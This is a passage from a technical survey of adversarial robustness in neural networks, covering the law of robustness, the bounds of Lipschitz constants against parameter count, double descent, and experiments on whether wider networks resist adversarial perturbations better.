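Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. Width clearly helps in this task, but the task contains only the features that must share the layer, so it can't be used to measure how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from superposition. Random two-layer networks stay fragile even when they have far more neurons than inputs, although they are untrained and so have no learned features to put in superposition.

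Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. They measured how well the overlap between the directions for different classes predicted an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so they must have exploited something besides crowding in that layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

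Features can also occupy fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons. Without a narrow layer, the transformer's final representation had 384 dimensions, but under the strongest weight penalty tested, six directions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the correlation rose to 0.79. A test of whether width reduces superposition therefore has to measure how many dimensions the trained network uses, as well as how many it has.

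## Why does fitting noisy data smoothly take many parameters?

Superposition suggests that a network can be fragile because it is too small for the features it has to represent. According to the law of robustness, a network can also be too small for its training data, because with too few parameters it can fit noisy labels only by being steep somewhere. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns, but the law implies that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that means about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

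A smooth fit has a small Lipschitz constant, Lip(f). The papers on the law use inputs of length about 1 and labels of +1 and −1. For an output of size 1, a Lipschitz constant of √d then rules out a sign change only for perturbations smaller than 1/√d of the input's length, and perturbations of about that size are enough to fool random networks.

### One bump per example

For random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, a smooth fit almost certainly exists. If the sphere has radius 1 in d dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 apart, and every pair among n points is at least 1 apart unless n is exponentially large in d. Placing a cone-shaped bump of radius 1/2 and height +1 or −1 at each input therefore fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 2.

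Describing this function takes d + 1 numbers per example, for the position and the label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) use a construction of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* to show that about nd parameters are enough. With only p parameters, where p is less than nd, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. The projected points lie closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant rises to about √(nd/p). By their law, no model with p parameters can have a much lower Lipschitz constant.

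### The two-layer conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, first proposed the law as a conjecture. They considered random inputs on the sphere with random labels, and conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits them satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ c√(n/m)

for some constant c, whatever the size of its weights and for any Lipschitz activation. Such a network has about md parameters, so √(n/m) is the same as √(nd/p).

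About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but the conjecture implies that Lip(f) is then at least √d. Keeping Lip(f) of order 1 would take about n neurons, one for each example. It is easy to build a ReLU network of that size from neurons of the form 10 · max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9), each of which outputs 1 at the training input xᵢ and 0 at all the others. Adding these neurons, each with the sign of its label, fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 10.

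Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is close to d, and for some polynomial activations. They also trained ReLU networks to memorise random labels and measured the largest gradient among 1,000 random inputs. With 10,000 examples and one neuron per example, this gradient stayed roughly constant as d rose from 10 to 5,000, but it grew in proportion to √d when the network had only 10n/d neurons. A sample of 1,000 inputs can miss the point where the gradient is largest, so these figures may underestimate Lip(f).

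### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke proved a law for nearly any kind of model with p parameters. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the lowest average squared error that any function can achieve on new data. Suppose that f does better than this on the training set:

(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε

Then, with high probability over the training data, every such f in the model class satisfies

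Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so σ² is positive. Otherwise the class could contain a smooth function that gives every label correctly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L stay within about L/√d of their average for most inputs.
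- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.

The factor ε/σ depends on the amount of noise. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, σ is about 0.2. A perfect fit then has ε = σ², so ε/σ is also about 0.2. If training stops before the network fits the noise, the law does not apply. This agrees with the theorem of Hou and colleagues that early stopping makes lazy training robust.

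The theorem also applies to deep networks. If a convolutional layer reuses a weight at many positions, that weight counts only once. Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the bound, because if only s of the p parameters are non-zero, s times a logarithm of p replaces p in it.

### Matching random labels by chance

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before anyone draws the data, and asks how likely it is to match n random labels. Isoperimetry gives

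P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f and c is a constant, equal to 1 for Gaussian inputs. The labels +1 and −1 are 2 apart, so at least one of them is at least 1 away from the average of f. The probability that f takes that value at a random input is therefore at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). For d = 784 and c = 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ when L = 1. When L = 28, which is √d, the formula gives more than 1 and so rules nothing out.

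About half of the n labels have the unlikely value. Leaving out constants, f therefore matches all the labels with probability at most exp(−nd/L²).

The next step covers every function in the class with a finite grid of parameter values, fine enough that each function is close to one on the grid. With 100 values for each parameter, the grid has 100ᵖ points. The probability that any function on it with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the data is at most

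exp(p · (a logarithm) − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). The proof needs bounded parameters because a grid over unbounded ones would be infinite.

For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke use the noise zᵢ in each label. If a function's training error is below σ² by ε, then with high probability the function is correlated with this noise, with the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) at least ε/4. A fixed smooth function is again extremely unlikely to be this correlated with the noise by chance.

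### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

With n = 60,000, d = 784 and p = 1,000,000, nd/p is about 47, so √(nd/p) is about 6.9. The table compares other sizes and omits constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ. For an output of size 1, the last column gives the longest perturbation that a Lipschitz constant of √(nd/p) could guarantee to be harmless.

| Parameters | Width of a two-layer network | √(nd/p) | Guaranteed distance, relative to input |
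|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 76 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,270 | 6.9 | 15% |
| 10,000,000 | 12,700 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 47,000,000 | 60,000 | 1.0 | 100% |

These figures describe how the bound scales, not what the theorem guarantees. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divides √(nd/p) by 512 and by the square root of a logarithm. For a million parameters, this lower bound is below 0.01. But the inputs have length 1, so any two are at most 2 apart, and any function that outputs +1 at one input and −1 at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Even with p = n, Peter's bound rises above 1 only when d is about a million or more. Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

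Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the scaling with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They assumed that MNIST digits effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, which puts nd between about one and ten million. In the experiments they cite, adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about three million. They consider this much closer to nd than to n. But the jump is proportionally about as close to n, which is 60,000, as to the low end of their prediction.

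For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had between 100 million and a billion at the time, so the lack of robust ImageNet classifiers might simply be due to networks being too small. In 2026, Hu and colleagues certified networks with one to two billion parameters, which is still below the estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which the paper takes to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The paper also cites a measurement of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters for 14 million images. According to the paper, such measurements may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under l-infinity attacks, while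 the law concerns training error and an l2 Lipschitz constant.

### When weights can be arbitrarily large

Without a limit on parameter size, a single parameter can be enough to fit noisy data smoothly. One real number could select which function to compute from a huge list. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that does this.

The signs of an input's coordinates divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells. If n is at most 2ᵈ/100, at least three quarters of the training inputs probably lie alone in their cell and away from its edges. There are 2^(2ᵈ) ways to label the cells +1 or −1. For each labeling, some function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5 matches the labels except near the cells' edges. The network contains all these functions, and its one adjustable parameter selects the function that fits the data.

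For d = 50 and 11 trillion examples, d^1.5 is about 350, while the law with p = 1 would require a Lipschitz constant of about 24 million. The activation function in this construction is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke can't write it down, and they leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

The general theorem did not settle the original two-layer conjecture, because the conjecture allows weights of any size. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise-linear activation, including the ReLU. The proof replaces the grid over weights with a grid over the functions the network can compute.

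It first rewrites the network as

f(x) = v·x + b + α₁ max(0, u₁·x − t₁) + α₂ max(0, u₂·x − t₂) + …

where each uⱼ has length 1. Each neuron adds a kink to the function along the hyperplane uⱼ·x = tⱼ. The rewriting merges neurons whose kinks coincide. For example, two such neurons with weights of 1,000,000 and −999,999 become one with a weight of 1.

Now choose a point on kink j that lies on no other kink, and cross the kink at a right angle. Only neuron j switches on or off there, so the slope of f changes by exactly αⱼ. The slope is between −Lip(f) and Lip(f) on both sides, which gives

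|αⱼ| ≤ 2 Lip(f)

Large original weights can't get around this bound, because it depends only on the function. For inputs on a sphere, the bound on αⱼ also depends on how far the kink is from the centre. The rewritten parameters are therefore bounded, a finite grid covers them, and the rest of the argument works as before. The result is

Lip(f) ≥ cε · √(n / (m log(Cmnd/ε)))

for inputs on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or for Gaussian inputs. The method fails on a circle, where each kink consists of only two points and the kinks of four neurons can nearly cancel.

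Smooth activations have no kinks. Two neurons can compute

[ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x)] / η

which stays smooth as η approaches zero, although the output weights ±1/η grow without limit. A bound on Lip(f) therefore doesn't bound the weights. With polynomially bounded weights, the theorem of Bubeck and Sellke covers these activations. With unlimited weights, Shmalo proves the conjecture for a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, and for two or three neurons in certain ranges of n and d. Most wider networks remain an open case.

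We also don't know whether the logarithm is necessary for ReLU networks, or whether networks with far fewer neurons than examples can achieve √(n/m). However, Shmalo constructs a network with 2n neurons that fits the data with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

### Other kinds of data

The factor d in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry. If all inputs lie on a line through the origin, for example, the position along the line is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 whose values don't cluster around their average at all. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved that for any data in a ball of radius 1, the bound becomes

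Lip(f) ≥ cε√(n/p)

For MNIST and a million parameters, √(n/p) is 0.24, which is too small to be informative. So once a network has more parameters than examples, the claim that it needs still more depends on how widely the data spread. This is a serious problem for applying the law to digits, because Gilmer and colleagues found that 1% of MNIST digits can lie far from most of the others. If the digits satisfied isoperimetry with 15 dimensions instead of 784, the figure of 6.9 would fall to 0.95.

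Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to every function, however many parameters it has:

Lip(f) ≥ cεn^(1/d)

As the number of points n in a d-dimensional ball grows, the points get closer together, so a function that fits the noise in neighbouring labels must eventually change quickly. The lower bound on how quickly it must change grows as n^(1/d), which becomes large only when n is exponentially large in d. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 when d = 784 and 3.0 when d = 10.

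Peter relaxed the assumptions in four other ways. One theorem allows data that concentrate less tightly than Gaussian data, as long as p is not too large compared with n. With its explicit constants, the theorem covers at most about 16 parameters per example, so it can't show that a smooth fit to high-dimensional data of this kind takes nd parameters. Peter also proved that some restriction on p is necessary. The other theorems cover mixtures of groups that concentrate to different degrees, networks with several outputs, and sequences in which each input depends on the one before.

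### Steep somewhere, or close to a boundary?

Lip(f) measures the steepest slope of f anywhere, which may be far from any input that matters. Suppose a robust classifier outputs values near +1 or −1, and we add a spike of height 2 and radius 0.01 at each mislabelled training example. The new function fits the noise and has a Lipschitz constant of about 200. But in high dimensions a random new input is far from every spike, so the classifier is almost as hard to attack there as before. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient.

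A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough for robustness either, because it only guarantees that the classification stays the same within a distance |f(x)|/Lip(f) of x, and f(x) may be close to zero. The function made of bumps has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but a random new input is about 1.4 from every training example and lies outside every bump. The function outputs zero there, so it can't classify new inputs even though it is smooth.

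Another problem is that multiplying f by 100 multiplies Lip(f) by 100 without changing any classification. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They start with a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size. If every classifier in the set errs on at least a share ε of new inputs, then any that beats the best of these error rates by ε on the training data has an average distance of at most order

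(1/ε) · √(p/(nd))

This holds for p ≥ n, under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classifiers. With p close to n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d. So a classifier with too few parameters is fragile at typical inputs, which the original law does not show. The theorem does not directly cover networks with continuously adjustable weights, but von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for these networks, using a stronger measure based on the gap between the output scores.

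None of these bounds says how robust accuracy on new inputs relates to the fit on the training set, which Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared loss. If f fits every training label exactly, an attacker who can move inputs by a distance r raises its training loss to at most (Lip(f) · r)². On new data, the loss is at least σ² even without an attack. The gap between the two losses under attack is therefore at least

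σ² − (Lip(f) · r)²

With 1% of labels flipped and Lip(f) · r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03, so a smooth function that has memorised noise can seem more robust on its training set than on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to recover the bound of order n^(1/d) on Lip(f). For functions whose loss under attack is small, they derive another bound that depends on r. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so neither can show whether a larger network would be more robust on new inputs.

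### Enough parameters, but still fragile

The law is a lower bound on Lip(f), so a network with nd parameters may be smooth but doesn't have to be. Shmalo trained ReLU networks to fit 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions. As the number of neurons rose from 24 to 384, √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7, but the steepest gradient found fell only from 5.5 to 4.8. One reason extra neurons may not help is that gradient flow can lead to a fragile solution at any width, as the theorem of Frei and colleagues shows.

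Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that the outcome depends on the model. They measure sensitivity at a new input x by ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖, the linear estimate of how much the output can change under a perturbation with the same norm as x. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow. This measure uses the slope of f at the input under attack, whereas Lip(f) uses the steepest slope anywhere.

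Their first model is a random-features model, which trains only its output weights and so has one parameter per neuron. For a smooth activation whose average slope is not zero, such as tanh, sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6) no matter how many neurons the model has. Adding neurons therefore never makes the model robust, even though the universal bound √(nd/p) shrinks towards zero. The proof requires n to be much smaller than d^1.5, so it does not cover the full MNIST training set.

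The second model is the linear approximation that describes lazy training. With an even activation, meaning ψ(−t) = ψ(t), its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), so about nd parameters are enough to make it robust. Wang and colleagues proved that lazily trained ReLU networks stay fragile at widths where p can far exceed nd. The two results are compatible because Bombari and colleagues assume that the model outputs zero before training, which removes the random function that Wang and colleagues' theorem depends on.

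The average slope of an even activation is zero, so the n^(1/6) bound does not apply to random-features models that use one. In experiments on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, random-features models with the activation t² were much less sensitive than those with tanh and the same number of parameters.

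## Do wider networks turn out more robust or less?

Training a model with enough parameters for a smooth fit doesn't necessarily produce one. In models simple enough to solve exactly, extra parameters can make the fitted function either more or less robust. In most experiments, wider neural networks have been harder to fool. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure and in what else changes along with the width.

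### Weights that the data barely constrain

A regression with two training examples shows both effects. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 1). The correct label is 1 for both, but noise has raised the second label to 1.1. A linear model can use only the first coordinate, the first two, or all three. With all three, many weight vectors fit both labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one.

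| Parameters | Fitted weights | Smallest change to (1, 0, 0) that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 and 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1, 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.995 |

A model with two parameters can fit two examples whose labels differ by 0.1 only by using the second coordinate. That coordinate differs by just 0.01 between the examples, so it needs a weight of 10, which an attacker can exploit. With a third parameter, the model can instead use the third coordinate, which differs by 1 and needs a weight of only 0.1.

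The fit is most fragile at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every label. Error on new data often peaks there too and falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent.

*The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) explains the peak in random-features models with angles, and the explanation doesn't require label noise. If the features are linear, the model pairs each direction that its features can express with a direction in the training data. It magnifies the input's component in that direction by 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The factor is 2 at 60° and about 57 at 89°. In simulations with 512 training examples and ReLU features, the largest angle approached 90° as the number of parameters approached 512, then fell.

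The paper calls every direction that changes the prediction "adversarial". But in its simulations, the true label tended to change along with the prediction in these directions, so the geometry explains sensitivity better than it explains adversarial examples.

### Fitting clean data can also do harm

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies data without label noise. The inputs are Gaussian with length about √d, and each label is exactly θ\*·x for a fixed vector θ\* of length 1. The attacker may add any perturbation of length ε that is perpendicular to θ\*, so the true label doesn't change.

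With fewer examples than dimensions, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is the projection of θ\* onto the span of the training inputs. This vector falls short of θ\* by some amount a along θ\* and has an unwanted part of length b perpendicular to it. On a new input, the prediction error is normal with variance a² + b², and the attacker can add εb to its size. The mean squared error under attack is therefore

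a² + (1 + ε²)b² + εb√(8(a² + b²)/π)

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, so it no longer fits the data exactly. The table applies the formula with four dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, which is only 0.4/√d of the input's length.

| Model | a | b | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, penalty of 3 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
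| Always predicting zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under attack, the exact fit does worse than a model that has learned nothing. The penalty helps because it shrinks b faster than it increases a. Without an attack, a and b matter equally and the best penalty is zero. The best penalty under attack grows with d/n, so a penalty that suits a small model is too weak for a larger one. Stopping training early has a similar effect, and in experiments it made shallow networks more robust on cleaned MNIST 1s and 3s.

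Adding parameters to this model also adds input dimensions for the attacker to use. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) avoids this by keeping the input one-dimensional. Its n training points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and all labelled +1. The model is a weighted sum of a constant and B sine and cosine waves, with B much larger than n. Some waves complete a whole number of cycles between neighbouring training points, so each has the same value at every training point, just as a constant does.

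The shortest solution divides the label between the constant and these waves. If the model favours the constant by a factor r, the constant gets a share of r/(r + B/n), up to constant factors. The waves add up to a tall spike at each training point and nearly cancel elsewhere, but they dip below zero right beside each spike. The fraction of inputs that fall in a dip is at most of order 1/r, so the classifier can be very accurate. But once B/n is well above r, the constant is too small to lift the dips above zero, and an attacker can move any input into a dip by shifting it a distance of order 1/n.

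Adding waves without favouring the constant more strongly therefore produces an accurate but completely vulnerable classifier. Robust functions that fit the data still exist, including the constant itself, but choosing the shortest weights doesn't produce them. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) makes the related point that earlier theory left open whether other ways of fitting every label could be more robust.

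### Random features under adversarial training

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives the exact error of a random-features model trained against l2 attacks. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels are a noisy linear function of them, and the number of neurons m, the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion. In this limit, the number of parameters can change without changing the input.

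When the attack is negligible, the usual double descent appears and an infinitely wide model is best. Under stronger attacks with ε up to 0.5, with three examples per dimension and no noise, the error is lowest at a width somewhat above the number of examples and rises after that. In the same setting with ε of 1 or more, the error peaks at a width beyond the number of examples and then falls, but never below the error of always predicting zero. Abundant data can make extra width more harmful. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, every added neuron increases the error. Simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples matched the theory closely.

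The title's "curse" depends partly on how the paper measures error. It compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the label of the original input, even if the perturbation has changed the correct answer. With ε = 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the true linear function has an average squared error of about 2.6, while always predicting zero gives 1.5. A model can therefore score worse by learning the true function.

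### Counting only attacks that preserve the true label

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, address this problem for classifiers. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the score that determines the true label. Suppose the true rule is the sign of w\*·x and the model has learned a weight vector w. A consistent l2 attack must be perpendicular to w\*, so it can exploit only the part of w perpendicular to w\*, written w⊥. The shortest one has length

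|w·x| / ‖w⊥‖

A model perfectly aligned with w\* has no consistent adversarial examples, however large the budget. No method achieves perfect alignment from a finite amount of Gaussian data, so some such examples always remain.

To study extra parameters, they let the label depend on d hidden factors. The learner fits a linear classifier to p noisy features of these factors, while the attacker changes the factors themselves. At first, adding features reveals more of the factors. After that, it reduces the noise in measuring them. They used adversarial training, tuned both its strength and a weight penalty, and compared three error rates.

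| Error rate | An input counts as an error if | Effect of adding features | In the limit of infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | Any perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong answer | Little change or a slight rise | Not derived |
| Consistent robust error | The model is already wrong, or a consistent attack makes it wrong | Falls | Rises |
| Consistent boundary error | The model is right, but a consistent attack makes it wrong | Little change or a slight rise | Falls |

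Consistent robust error is the sum of the clean error and the consistent boundary error. If extra features cut the clean error from 20% to 14% and raise the boundary error from 10% to 12%, the total falls from 30% to 26%. The larger model is then right more often under attack, even though an attacker can change more of its correct answers.

In the extreme limit, the model's correlation with the true rule shrinks towards zero and the clean error rises. This raises the total error and leaves fewer correct answers to overturn, so both trends reverse. A trained two-layer ReLU network showed the same pattern on the same kind of data. Because this setup represents random features or lazy training, the theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

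### Width under ordinary training

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of width under ordinary training in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and a fixed depth. They trained each network for up to 1,000 epochs with a weight penalty and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They then attacked 1,000 test images at a range of l2 budgets.

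Wider networks had considerably lower error rates under attack in all three families. Clean accuracy improved too, but robustness kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had levelled off, so the gain didn't come only from making fewer ordinary mistakes.

A wide network could also seem robust because the attack failed. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the budget after each one. It can fail if the steps are badly chosen or the gradients are uninformative. Gupta and colleagues checked for six known kinds of failure and found none. They also saw the same trend with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a random search that needs no gradients.

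The steepest gradients near the test images gave an estimate of each network's Lipschitz constant. For the fully connected and residual networks, lower estimates were associated with higher robust accuracy, which agrees with the law of robustness.

Training time can hide the effect of width. Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they reached 99% training accuracy. In one set of runs, the narrow networks needed up to seven epochs and the widest only two. Further training keeps increasing the distance between the data and the decision boundary even after every answer is correct, so the wide networks had less time to increase theirs. When all the networks trained for seven epochs, the average distance grew with width up to 16,384 neurons per layer.

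Comparisons between published models are much weaker evidence about width. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that average attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, across models from ResNet50 to the much larger DINOv2-G. These models also differ in architecture, training data and training method. The average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which don't search for the worst small perturbation.

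### Width under adversarial training

Early experiments gave conflicting answers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) argued that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification. Gupta and colleagues report that Madry's team found wider networks more robust to PGD, and that Borji replicated this in 2022. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) questioned the finding in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. According to Hassani and Javanmard, Wu's team found wider networks more accurate on clean images but often less stable under perturbation, which could make them less robust overall. Vilucchio and colleagues later gave an exact form of this split between errors on clean images and answers changed by perturbation.

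In 2023, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, proposed a reason why width should help. Mean-field theory describes a wide random network by the averages of its weights and signals. At the start of training, the change in output that an attack can cause is at most proportional to

ε · ω^(L/2)

where L is the number of layers and ω grows with the variance of the weights. Adversarial training reduces this quantity by shrinking the weights. When ω starts at 1, the variance after a short time t is 1 − cεt/m times its initial value, for some constant c, so the weights of a wider network shrink more slowly.

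Depth makes the shrinkage worse, because its effect compounds from layer to layer. Kumano and colleagues measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. For a network without shortcut connections it is proportional to

L · (1 − cεLt/m)

A deeper network starts with more capacity but loses it faster, and to prevent this the width must grow like L², where L is the number of layers. If the weights shrink too far, the gradients vanish and training fails. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to ε = 0.3 per pixel, a 20-layer network with 256 neurons per layer couldn't be trained, but one with 512 could. Shortcut connections, which let the signal bypass layers, remove this problem.

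The theory covers only early training, so the results after 200 epochs are a separate test. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The total change to an image can have a Euclidean length of up to 30% of a typical digit's. All the networks have shortcut connections, and those in each row have the same number of trainable weights.

| Trainable weights | 5 layers | 20 layers |
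|---|---|---|
| 312,500 | 45.8% (width 250) | 8.7% (width 125) |
| 1,250,000 | 79.2% (width 500) | 48.1% (width 250) |
| 5,000,000 | 89.8% (width 1,000) | 73.4% (width 500) |

At every size, the wider and shallower network was much more robust. Networks of the same width had similar accuracy whatever their depth, and the pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. The narrowest networks did about as well as guessing, so some of the gain from width may come from being able to train at all. The experiment also didn't vary capacity separately from width, so it is better evidence for the link between width and robustness than for the proposed mechanism.

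*Concave Certificates* (2026) studied overfitting instead, in networks adversarially trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth, although many older bounds on this gap suggest that it would. A network with a small gap can still have poor robustness if its accuracy is low on both sets.

### What scaling has achieved

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under l-infinity attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years, often through very large models. They fitted scaling laws, which predict performance from resources such as computing power, and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

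*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. Its best model beat the previous record under AutoAttack by 3%. The paper also found that many models could be smaller and take less computation to train. It concludes that further progress needs more efficient training and better architectures, not just larger scale.

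*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a case study of language models of different sizes, adversarially trained as spam classifiers. It measures the computation needed to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% and keep it there without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. Larger models need fewer adversarial examples, but each round of training takes more computation. No model reached the target when trained with a weaker attack. These attacks change text, so the figures don't apply to l2 budgets on images.

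Training settings can also matter more than architecture. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a larger wide residual network. The settings used for adversarial training affected average boundary measurements more than the choice of architecture did, and whether the network had adversarial training at all mattered far more than either.

### Why the findings conflict

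Whether extra parameters appear to help or hurt robustness can depend on the range of model sizes compared. In the two-example regression, adding a second parameter makes the model ten times more fragile, and adding a third reverses nearly all of that increase. Extra parameters will therefore appear to help in a study that starts at the interpolation threshold and to hurt in one that ends there. The threshold also depends on the task. An MNIST network with 312,500 weights has about five per training image, which is plenty for ordinary training, but fitting the images robustly can take many more.

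The attack budget can also reverse a result. In Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, infinite width is best when the attack is negligible, but not when it is stronger. Robust accuracy at a single budget is therefore a poor summary, and testing a range of budgets, as Gupta and colleagues did, is more informative.

Using the same settings at every size isn't always fair either. Donhauser and colleagues found that the best penalty grows with the number of parameters per example, so a fixed penalty puts large models at a disadvantage. Von Berg and colleagues stopped training at a fixed training accuracy, which also put their wide networks at a disadvantage. Ideally, a study would tune the penalty and training time separately for each width. Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the penalty and training attack this way in their solvable model.

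The exact results for linear and random-features models hold for the data they assume. They show that extra parameters can reduce robustness, but not how often this happens in networks that learn their own features. For trained networks, sound comparisons vary the width while keeping the data, depth and attack quality the same. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these comparisons favour wider networks under ordinary training. The best evidence for adversarial training comes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and also favours wider networks.

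None of this contradicts the theorems showing that networks stay fragile at any width, because those theorems compare a network with the most robust classifier possible, while the experiments compare wide networks with narrow ones.
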